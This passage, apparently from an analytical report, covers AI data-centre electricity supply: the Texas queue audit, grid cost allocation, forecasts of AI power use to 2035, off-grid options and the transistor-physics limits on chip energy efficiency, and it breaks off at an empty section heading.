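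Texas is the most extreme example. By July 2026, large customers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand, set that month, was 91 GW. If all those data centres used GB200s, they would hold about 380 million H100e, 19 times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", as quoted by Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

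Deposits make speculative requests more expensive, but the amounts vary widely. SPP's application fee and study deposits total at most about $335,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked most large customers for security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter its first group study, Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a gigawatt site, enough to deter a speculator but not a company with financing and a customer.

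Refund rules also affect the length of the queue. Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of its remaining security, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A gigawatt project that had posted $50 million could lose at least $40 million. A loss that large should discourage weak projects from entering the queue, but it also discourages those already in it from leaving. Texas may have to offer larger refunds if it wants to shorten the queue quickly.

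Readiness rules require evidence that a project is real. In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants for sites of 75 MW or more to show that they control the land and to disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state. Disclosure should expose duplicate requests within Texas, but not those in other states.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre in the queue before approving any more connections. ERCOT halted Batch Zero. The order covers data centres of every type and size, but according to National Law Review, it probably exempts projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and projects that generate all their own power and don't connect to ERCOT.

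The audit covers ownership, subsidies, electricity, water and effects on neighbours. It could help serious developers by removing weaker projects ahead of them in the queue. However, Abbott did not set criteria for passing, so a developer could answer every question and still not know whether its project qualified (National Law Review, *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*). The pause also made planning harder, and officials warned that it could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

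In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

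ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings on 17 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that about 95% of the projects surveyed had responded, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, and the legislature's regular session normally runs until about the end of May. If she keeps her promise, a project that was waiting for approval in August 2026 could still be waiting in summer 2027.

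Construction continued on projects that already had approval. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene were complete. The pause therefore has little effect on the number of digital workers in 2026, but it could reduce the number in 2028 or 2029, when projects now in the queue might otherwise have opened.

### Who pays, and what happens to household bills

Data centres can raise other customers' bills by requiring new transmission lines and by increasing demand for scarce generating capacity.

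In the PJM region, a customer whose request goes through the main queue pays for the upgrades it requires. But many data centres connect through a local utility's own planning process, and the utility spreads the cost of upgrades over all customers in its area, based on each one's demand at the peak hour. A data centre that connects as planned pays a large share, but if it never connects or uses less power than expected, other customers pay for lines they didn't need. Buckeye, a power supplier in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Virginia had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

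Scarce generating capacity affects bills over a wider area, because old and new plants receive the same price in PJM's auctions. PJM's independent market monitor said data centres, including ones not yet built, were responsible for about $23 billion of the cost of three auctions held in 2024 and 2025. Each auction covers one year, so this averages almost $8 billion a year, or about $115 for each of the 67 million people in the region. Households don't pay all of it directly, because businesses use much of the electricity.

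PJM's plan to buy extra capacity for its shortfall would add less. The average price could be at most $555 per megawatt per day, so 6,831 MW would cost up to $1.4 billion a year, or about $20 per person. FERC approved much of the plan in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027, partly because PJM hadn't shown that it would divide the costs fairly. PJM would charge utilities and other electricity suppliers, and the states would decide how to split those charges between households and data centres (POWER Magazine, 2026).

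However, data centres don't always raise bills. When a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants, so everyone else's share falls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew faster. Because their data covered 2019 to 2024, before PJM's capacity became so scarce, the finding is weak evidence about how the next large data centres there will affect bills.

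### Federal rules for large loads

In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers. ERCOT isn't one of them, because its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The orders cover application and study procedures, protection of other customers from upgrade costs, sites that share a connection with a power plant, service for sites that can reduce their demand, and joint studies of data centres and nearby power plants. The orders do not themselves change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

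All six operators have now filed proposals. The table summarises how they would handle costs and connections, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

| Grid operator | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| PJM | 12-month joint study; earlier connection for sites that can cut demand within five minutes; utilities handle cost recovery in separate filings |
| SPP (central states) | Limit on the upgrade costs that other customers share |
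| MISO (Midwest and South) | Standard cost-recovery contracts, financial security and a public dashboard |
| New York | Separate procedures for large loads, with security agreements and published upgrade summaries |
| New England | Large customers pay for their upgrades and an exit fee if they leave; those wanting uninterrupted service must bring new power supply |
| California | Local utilities stay in charge; temporary flexible connections |

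SPP's limit is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection, whichever is lower, so the $25 million figure applies to any site above 50 MW. If a gigawatt site needed $1.2 billion of upgrades, as in Buckeye's example, it would pay about 98% of the cost itself. That would add only a few per cent to the cost of a gigawatt AI data centre, which is tens of billions of dollars. Most developers would probably accept the charge if it got them connected sooner.

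FERC has limited power over who loses electricity in a shortage. PJM wanted to cut off large new sites before other customers if they hadn't arranged enough new generation. In October, FERC rejected this, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM may keep a register of large sites, but state officials have to decide which customers lose power first (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). PJM has since proposed letting sites choose a service that it can interrupt, starting in March 2027, but FERC has yet to approve this.

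### Local opposition

Even in Texas, long considered an easy place to build, residents of both parties have fought data centre projects over electricity, water and pollution from gas generators. In Abilene, rents have risen by nearly 50%, according to Kern. Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs there, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The city expects about $30 million a year in revenue from the project, but residents who rent may be worse off.

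Developers can reduce some of this opposition by paying for upgrades and using less water, but they can't so easily make up for higher rents or an unwanted power plant. Opposition also makes timing harder to predict, because a council vote or an election can stop a project that has already passed its technical studies.

### How China builds faster

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, which raised its total by 16% to 3,890 GW, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it added capacity roughly four times as fast relative to its electricity use.

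About 435 GW of China's additions were solar and wind, which can't be relied on to run at full power when demand peaks. But China also opened about 78 GW of coal plants, more than all US additions. China's peak demand rose by almost 60 GW between 2024 and 2025, to about 1,510 GW. PJM, whose grid is far smaller, is struggling to prepare for 32 GW of growth over six years.

China also builds transmission lines quickly. The line from Hami, in the far west, to Chongqing is 2,260 km long and can carry 8 GW, and its construction took from August 2023 to June 2025. SunZia is less than half as long and carries 3 GW. Its construction has also taken only a few years, and most of the difference in total time comes from the 15 years it took to get permission.

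State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, can plan and own a line across many provinces, and local residents are much less able to stop it. China also makes its own transformers in large numbers. The company plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan ($570 billion) from 2026 to 2030, often building before customers have asked for the power. This risks leaving expensive lines and plants underused, and the new coal plants add to pollution. But a Chinese data centre is less likely to wait years for electricity, and American export controls on advanced chips probably limit how many digital workers China can run more than electricity does.

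## How much electricity could AI get by 2030 and 2035?

Published forecasts for 2030 range from an average of about 50 GW for AI worldwide to a peak of 100 GW for AI in the United States alone. They differ partly because some are for energy used over a year and others are for peak capacity, and partly because they are based on different assumptions about how quickly developers can get round grid connection delays.

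### What the forecasts count

Data centres of all kinds used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh the IEA projected a year earlier. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* splits the IEA figures by type. AI-focused data centres are projected to grow from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, and the others from 330 to 480 TWh. For 2035, the IEA's 2025 report projected about 1,200 TWh for all data centres in its central case, with scenarios from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

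The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, excluding the electricity used to cool them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

Other forecasts are for peak capacity. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI added that more than 100 GW worldwide was plausible. In 2025, Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW as early as 2028. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the figure forecast a year earlier.

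*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only the largest single system, whose power needs have doubled every year. At that pace, the largest system would need 9 GW in June 2030.

The table converts these figures to average gigawatts. For peak capacity, it assumes that data centres draw 75% of their peak on average.

| What the figure counts | Year | As published | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, worldwide | 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
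| All data centres, worldwide | 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| AI-focused data centres, worldwide | 2025 | 155 TWh | 18 GW |
| AI-focused data centres, worldwide | 2030 | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| AI servers without cooling, worldwide | 2027 | 258 TWh | 29 GW |
| AI capacity, worldwide (2025 forecast) | 2030 | over 100 GW | over 75 GW |
| AI capacity, US (2025 forecast) | 2030 | over 50 GW | over 38 GW |
| AI capacity, US (2026 trend) | 2030 | 100 GW | 75 GW |
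| Largest single AI system | 2030 | 9 GW | 7 GW |

### Checking the forecasts against power in use

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at the same time. It multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and electrical losses.

If that requirement roughly doubled during 2025, it averaged about 21 GW over the year. The IEA's average of 18 GW is close to this, and perhaps a little high, since some chips were not yet installed and few run at full power all the time.

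Companies will probably have sold about 30 million more H100e by the end of 2026. At roughly 850,000 H100e per gigawatt, which is typical of new Nvidia sites, these need another 35 GW, bringing the total to 65 GW. If installation takes one or two quarters, 45 to 55 GW of that will be in operation by then. At 75% of peak, 50 GW would use about 330 TWh a year, or 70% of the IEA's figure for AI in 2030.

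The IEA's projection implies that growth will slow sharply. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but tripling in five years requires growth of only 25% a year. The IEA argues that shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment make faster growth less likely before 2030, but that it could be possible afterwards.

The 2025 forecast from EPRI and Epoch AI looks low for a different reason, which is that it seems to have started from too low a figure. It put US AI capacity at 5 GW and assumed this was half the world's total, implying 10 GW worldwide. The later chip-based estimate implies about 20 GW for the same date. The forecast's tenfold growth over five years would take 10 GW to 100 GW, but the same growth from the 30 GW of late 2025 would give about 300 GW.

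The 50 GW starting point is uncertain too. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have only 19 to 24 GW of total power. The remaining chips must be in smaller sites, in older data centres or in storage, and nobody has published a reliable split.

The 9 GW extrapolation has held up well so far. It implied that the largest system would have about 0.75 GW in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana as the largest site that month, with 1.04 GW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend gives 2.1 GW. But no site that Epoch AI tracks is planned to reach anywhere near 9 GW.

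### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100e at 1.1 GW, or 640,000 per gigawatt. The site uses Amazon's own chips, and sites with newer Nvidia chips get more computing power per gigawatt. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of each site's computing power with its ranking of sites by electrical power. It adds 20% for cooling and losses at Amazon and Meta sites and 40% at the others, in line with Epoch AI's usual assumptions.

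| Site | Date | H100e | IT power | H100e per GW of IT power | H100e per GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Late 2026 | 0.82 million | 1.04 GW | 0.79 million | 0.66 million |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Late 2026 | 1.1 million | 0.95 GW | 1.16 million | 0.83 million |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | Late 2026 | 1.0 million | 0.82 GW | 1.21 million | 0.87 million |
| New Carlisle, as planned | 2028 | 1.7 million | 1.93 GW | 0.88 million | 0.74 million |
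| Hyperion (Meta), as planned | 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.63 GW | 2.27 million | 1.89 million |

The 20 million H100e of late 2025, at 30 GW, averaged about 670,000 H100e per gigawatt. Abilene has 30% more per gigawatt than that average, and Hyperion could have almost three times the average, presumably with chips from Nvidia's next generation or later. But the Hyperion figure depends on plans for hardware that has barely begun to ship. Epoch AI also says that about one in five of its IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the differences between Abilene and Colossus 2 could be due to errors in the estimates.

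These ratios depend on total power as well as on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes that the chips draw only about 40% of an AI data centre's electricity. If a new cooling system cut the overhead at Abilene from 40% to 20%, the site could run a sixth more chips on the same connection.

### Forecasting from supply and from desired use

Most forecasts start from what companies can build or plan to build. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory multiplies equipment shipments by assumptions about utilisation and cooling, and the IEA extends that method worldwide. EPRI's 2026 forecast instead counts existing and announced construction projects and assumes that some will fail. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* also reports that expected server shipments were a key input to the IEA's 2025 forecast.

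This method works well for two or three years ahead, because the chips are already on order and the buildings are under construction. It is weaker after that. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and plans for more than 9 GW by 2029, so a forecast for 2029 depends heavily on how much of the remaining capacity gets built.

Electricity use can also be forecast from the work that people might want AI to do. In 2026 some researchers argued that supply-based forecasts miss what would happen if AI did a large share of the world's work, since running the models could then take far more electricity than training them. One demand-based calculation assumes that a working day's worth of output takes about 12 million tokens, including those the model rereads, at $1.40 per million. That comes to about $17, of which about 60% pays for running the model. Electricity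 accounts for 12% of that share, or about $1.20, which buys 20 kWh at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A billion digital workers would then use 5,000 TWh over 250 working days, which is an average of 570 GW over the year, or about 15% of the world's electricity.

The calculation is intended as an exploration rather than a forecast. Prices may not reflect energy costs, and AI work may not divide neatly into human working days. Harder work could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. The first version assumed 140 million tokens at $5 per million. A later version used lower numbers for both, based on data from real agents, which cut the estimated electricity need about forty-fold.

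The revised result still looks high. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $8.75 billion a year spread over four years, while its electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost at most $580 million a year. Electricity would be about 6% of the total, half the share used in the calculation. A count based on chips gives an even lower figure: at 15 workers per H100e and 850,000 H100e per gigawatt, a billion workers need only 78 GW of capacity for inference.

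The two methods give different results mainly because they estimate different things. A supply forecast estimates what companies will build and leaves out any demand they cannot meet. A forecast based on desired use includes that unmet demand, which can be huge, but does not estimate how much power will be available. Supply is the better basis for estimating digital workforce capacity, which does not depend on use. Desired use matters indirectly, because companies that expect more demand will build more.

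The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks. Efficiency gains alone therefore don't determine how much electricity AI will need.

### Ways round the grid

According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), American data centres lack grid connections rather than electricity, and many developers are looking for ways to avoid the wait for one.

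#### On-site gas

A developer can put gas turbines or engines beside the data centre and run them until the grid connection is ready, or permanently. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky, but larger projects usually have to wait for equipment. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives lead times of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for reciprocating engines, which resemble very large car engines.

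A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the site needs. Vergueiro's *The Gigawatt Gap* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that gas plants cost $1,290 per kilowatt. With the spare capacity, the plants would cost $1.7 to $2.2 billion per gigawatt of demand, plus fuel.

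The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If this is the generators' total capacity, they could reliably supply only 9 to 21 GW of demand. Satellite images show that about a fifth of US projects have started clearing land or building. Pollution is a serious drawback near towns. Nitrogen dioxide, which worsens lung diseases, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 after its gas turbines arrived.

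#### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels produce 15% to 25% of their peak output on average, so a data centre that relied on them alone would need 4 to 7 GW of panels for each gigawatt of demand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025) estimates that such a site would need 20,000 acres (80 km²) and 30,000 workers if the panels turned to follow the sun. Fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, because crews can pack them closer and install them faster.

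If installed panels cost $1 per watt and batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour, 5 GW of panels and 18 hours of storage for a constant 1 GW load would cost about $8.6 billion. That is four or five times as much as gas plants, though there is no fuel to buy. China makes about 1,000 GW of panels a year, enough for 140 to 250 GW of constant demand, but US trade barriers limit how many panels American developers can buy.

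The largest solar park, Gonghe Talatan in China, has 15 GW of panels and produces about 3 GW on average. No gigawatt-scale AI data centre runs on solar and batteries alone. A week of winter cloud would exhaust any affordable battery. Gas generators could cover those weeks, so solar may do more to save fuel than to replace generators.

#### Using less at peak hours

A data centre that cuts its demand in the few peak hours of the year needs less new equipment. A Duke University study found that US grids could accept another 76 GW if the new data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual energy, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year or partially for longer.

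The lost computing would cost very little, since 0.25% of a year's use of the site is worth about $22 million at New Carlisle's price. Batteries could reduce this loss by covering part of the cut. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, largely because AI servers' power use can swing by more than half their rated load within a second.

The 76 GW is probably an upper limit for the country, because the spare capacity may not be where developers have land and a suitable substation, and most grid operators' rules for such cuts are still proposals. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Even so, this spare capacity is probably the cheapest large source of power available before 2030.

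#### Spreading computing over many sites

A local grid may have 100 MW to spare even when it cannot supply a gigawatt. Inference suits smaller sites because separate requests can run in different buildings. Much of the world's AI computing is already outside the largest campuses. In late 2025, 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, around 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

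Training is harder to divide among sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. EPRI says developers have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW training run could use a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres, which would need a lot of fibre-optic cable, but it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading out also means more land deals, permits and local disputes per gigawatt.

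#### Nuclear power

Technology companies have signed many nuclear agreements, but few will deliver power by 2030. Conditional deals for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, rose from 25 to 45 GW in about a year, according to Development Docket's *Data Center Electricity Demand Surged 17% in 2025, Will Double by 2030* (2026). No such reactor operates commercially in the United States.

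Vergueiro lists the larger nuclear deals. Microsoft's is the earliest, for 835 MW from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in 2028. Google has ordered 500 MW for 2030 or later, Meta's first new reactors could arrive in 2032, and Amazon is backing 5 GW by 2039. Goldman Sachs estimates that reactors cost $6,400 to $12,700 per kilowatt to build, five to ten times as much as gas plants. Nuclear power could therefore supply a few gigawatts by 2035, and more if the first reactors arrive on time and later ones become cheaper.

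### Can buyers pay for faster supply?

Patel and Dean argue that power will not hold AI back for long, because generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost. Paying twice the usual price for generation therefore adds about 7% to the total, and may get the site running much sooner. The Goldman Sachs figure for gas supports the 7% estimate, since with spare generators it comes to 5% to 7% of New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt.

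Idle chips are much more expensive. If chips make up 65% of the cost of a $35 billion site and lose their value over three years, each month of delay wastes about $630 million. Paying twice as much for the site's gas generation would add roughly $2 billion, which would be worthwhile if it shortened the delay by three or four months.

The same reasoning applies to the manufacturers. Patel and Dean estimate that the three biggest turbine makers expect to earn $100 billion over five years for about 100 GW of turbines, while investing $5 billion a year across all their businesses. An extra $100 billion from AI companies would equal 20 years of that investment. The 100 GW estimate is probably too low, since GE Vernova alone would make about that much in five years at its planned output. A higher total would only give buyers more turbines to bid for.

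In the short run, though, higher prices mostly change who gets the equipment. An AI company that outbids a utility for a turbine gets its data centre running but delays the utility's plant. The total supply of equipment grows only when manufacturers build factories and train workers. They are wary of doing so because turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers still face waits of several years.

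Delays and cancellations also count against the strongest version of the argument. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment, even though developers had a strong incentive to pay more. NYU DRI puts waits for transformers at four to five years, but Foley & Lardner gives one to three years for large power transformers, so the longest waits are probably not typical.

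Workers may be just as hard to get. Building Stargate Abilene, a 1.2 GW site, takes more than 5,000 workers. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000. The United States has around 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Higher wages can attract people from other projects, and factories could assemble more of each data centre in advance, but neither would help much within a year.

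Analysts disagree about how serious the shortage will be. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing, and McKinsey's *Powering AI* considers a short-term power shortfall likely. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up with demand, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. The disagreement is partly about timing. Most of the equipment for a site due in 2027 already has a buyer, so a company that pays more can do little except take equipment from someone else. Manufacturers have time to expand for a site due in 2031, and a firm order with a large deposit gives them a reason to.

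### Low, middle and high figures

These estimates are for the peak power, including cooling, of AI data centres operating worldwide at the end of each year. They start from 50 GW at the end of 2026, after additions of about 25 GW that year. The energy figures assume an average draw of 75% of peak.

| Case | Capacity in 2030 | Energy at that rate | Capacity in 2035 | Energy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
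| Low | 80 GW | 530 TWh a year | 120 GW | 790 TWh a year |
| Middle | 170 GW | 1,100 TWh a year | 350 GW | 2,300 TWh a year |
| High | 300 GW | 2,000 TWh a year | 800 GW | 5,300 TWh a year |

In the low case, additions fall to about 8 GW a year, and AI gets slightly more electricity in 2030 than the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres. Additions would probably fall this far only if AI investment collapsed, because the five largest planned sites alone should reach 9 GW of IT power by 2028. Patel and Dean describe such a case, in which investment crashes around 2029 and grows by only 5% a year from 2032.

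In the middle case, AI capacity grows by 30 GW a year to 2030 and about 35 GW a year after that. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the United States would mean 200 GW worldwide if the country had half the total, as EPRI assumed, or 133 GW if it had three-quarters, its share of computing power in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The middle case's 170 GW is about halfway between these two totals. US data centres of all kinds used 256 TWh in 2025, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. On the same basis, 100 GW of AI capacity would use about 15%. Reaching 100 GW in four years is hard but possible if on-site gas and flexible demand each provide 10 to 20 GW and ordinary grid connections speed up.

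This is well above the IEA's path, and by 2035 AI alone would use more than all data centres do in the IEA's highest scenario. The main reason is that AI had already reached about 70% of the IEA's 2030 figure by the end of 2026. Manufacturers also have several years to respond to high prices.

In the high case, annual additions grow by 40% a year until they reach about 100 GW in 2030, then stay at that level. The extra electricity each year would be around two-thirds of the world's recent annual growth in demand, so most of it would have to come from new plants built for AI. China's recent additions show that construction on this scale is possible, but mostly in a country that cannot freely buy the best chips. AI uses even more power in Patel and Dean's explosive scenario, reaching twice current US generation in 2036. That scenario assumes that AI has already made the economy grow by 30%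 a year.

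## Which physical limits do chips face?

The 350 GW in the middle case for 2035 would run twice as many digital workers if chips did twice as many operations per joule. The main obstacle is the behaviour of electrons in very small transistors and wires. Some limits come from laws of nature, while others apply only to silicon transistors as manufacturers build them today. Engineers know how to get past several of the latter, but the methods cost too much.

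### Why each switch costs energy

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, along a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, controls the channel through a thin layer of insulator. When the gate has no voltage, an energy barrier in the channel holds back nearly all the electrons. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier and lets current flow.

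The gate stores charge, and so does the wire that leads to it. The charge they hold per volt is their capacitance, C. To raise them to the supply voltage V, the circuit draws a charge of C × V, and the supply provides V joules for each unit of charge. Switching on and off again therefore costs:

energy = C × V²

Half of this energy turns into heat when the charge flows in, and the other half when it drains out. Some experimental circuits recover part of the charge, but ordinary processors don't.

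*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and today's supply voltage at roughly 0.7 V. At those values, charging and discharging a centimetre of wire takes about 1 picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. That is more than six times the 0.15 pJ the paper gives for an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers.

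### How shrinking saved energy, and why it stopped

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink in proportion. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and switch faster. The table shows one generation of shrinking to 0.7 times the old size, first with the voltage falling in proportion, as Dennard assumed, and then with the voltage fixed.

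| Change in one generation | Voltage also falls to 0.7× | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Energy per switch | 0.34× | 0.7× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× |
| Power per area | 1× | 2× |

Under Dennard's rule, the energy needed to switch a transistor fell by two-thirds with each chip generation, so a chip with twice as many transistors, all running faster, gave off no more heat.

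Manufacturers followed the rule loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 V from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 V per micrometre, until the 130 nm generation, which ran at around 1.3 V. At that rate, the 32 nm generation would have needed 0.32 V, less than half what processors use now. Power per area still rose 30-fold over the period, largely because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation instead of raising them by 40%.

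The voltage then nearly stopped falling. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), clock speeds stopped rising in 2007. Shrinking transistors still saved energy after that, but much less per generation.

### The 60-millivolt limit

A transistor never switches off completely, because a few electrons always have enough energy to cross the barrier. The number of electrons falls exponentially with energy, at a rate that depends on temperature. At 300 K (27 °C), changing the gate voltage by 60 millivolts changes the current by at most a factor of ten.

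Suppose a transistor has a threshold voltage of 300 mV, the point at which it turns on. At room temperature, with the gate at zero, it leaks one hundred-thousandth of the current that flows at the threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold to 240 mV, the transistor leaks ten times as much. At 100 °C, reducing the current tenfold takes 74 mV instead of 60 mV, so the original transistor leaks about nine times as much as at room temperature.

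Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage doesn't help much, because the current that charges the next gate depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found that transistors had already reached the best compromise at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 V. Reducing both voltages further would have raised total power for the same speed.

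Leakage is therefore partly a design choice. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that a chip uses the least energy for a given speed when its leakage power is about 30% of its active power, and that anything from 20% to 100% is nearly as efficient. A chip with hardly any leakage would need a higher supply voltage to run at the same speed, and would use more energy overall.

Better transistors have since lowered the supply voltage to 0.7 V. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to control leakage and 0.3 V to provide enough current. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, going from 0.7 to 0.5 V would save only about half the energy. The theoretical minimum for a working switch is 36 mV, but Ho and colleagues reasonably doubt that complex circuits could work at that voltage, because the on and off currents would differ only about fourfold.

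Uneven manufacturing also keeps voltages up. In 2006, leakage varied tenfold between chips, equivalent to a difference of about 100 mV in threshold voltage. Designers had to allow for both the leakiest and the slowest chips. Dennard and colleagues estimated that a chip without this variation could use half as much energy per operation.

#### Slower circuits, and more of them

Chip designers usually respond to power limits by using more transistors and running each one more slowly. Two arithmetic units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, but can run at a lower voltage. This suits AI well because a model's calculations split easily into parallel parts. An H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than many desktop processors of 2005, but has 80 billion transistors. However, this approach needs more silicon to do the same work, so it is a poor choice when wafers and packaging are scarcer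 than power.

#### Ways past the limit

Cheung argues in *On the 60 mV/dec @300 K Limit for MOSFET Subthreshold Swing* that the 60 mV figure, often called fundamental, depends partly on the material of the transistor's source. The statistics of electron energies are a law of nature, but the energy levels available to electrons vary between materials. In silicon, the number of levels increases smoothly with energy, whereas in nickel it drops sharply above a certain energy. A nickel source could therefore, in principle, give a much sharper switch. Cheung admits that this drop may not occur at the boundary between the nickel and the channel, where nobody had measured the levels.

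Electrons in a tunnelling transistor pass through the energy barrier instead of over it. MIT EECS's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics* describes one made from ultrathin semiconductors, and Physics World puts its supply voltage at 0.3 V. A given circuit would use 82% less switching energy at 0.3 V than at 0.7 V. A team led by The Hong Kong Polytechnic University described another tunnelling transistor in *Science* in August 2026, according to Electronics For You. Both are laboratory devices. The fin-shaped transistor took about 12 years to get from the laboratory to mass production, so a tunnelling transistor on that schedule would reach mass production after 2035.

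Cooling the chip also helps, because the limit is proportional to absolute temperature. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is 15 mV. But even a perfect refrigerator would use 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from 77 K to room temperature, so the chip would have to run at half its normal voltage to break even. Real refrigerators use several times more energy than that.

### Barriers a few atoms thick

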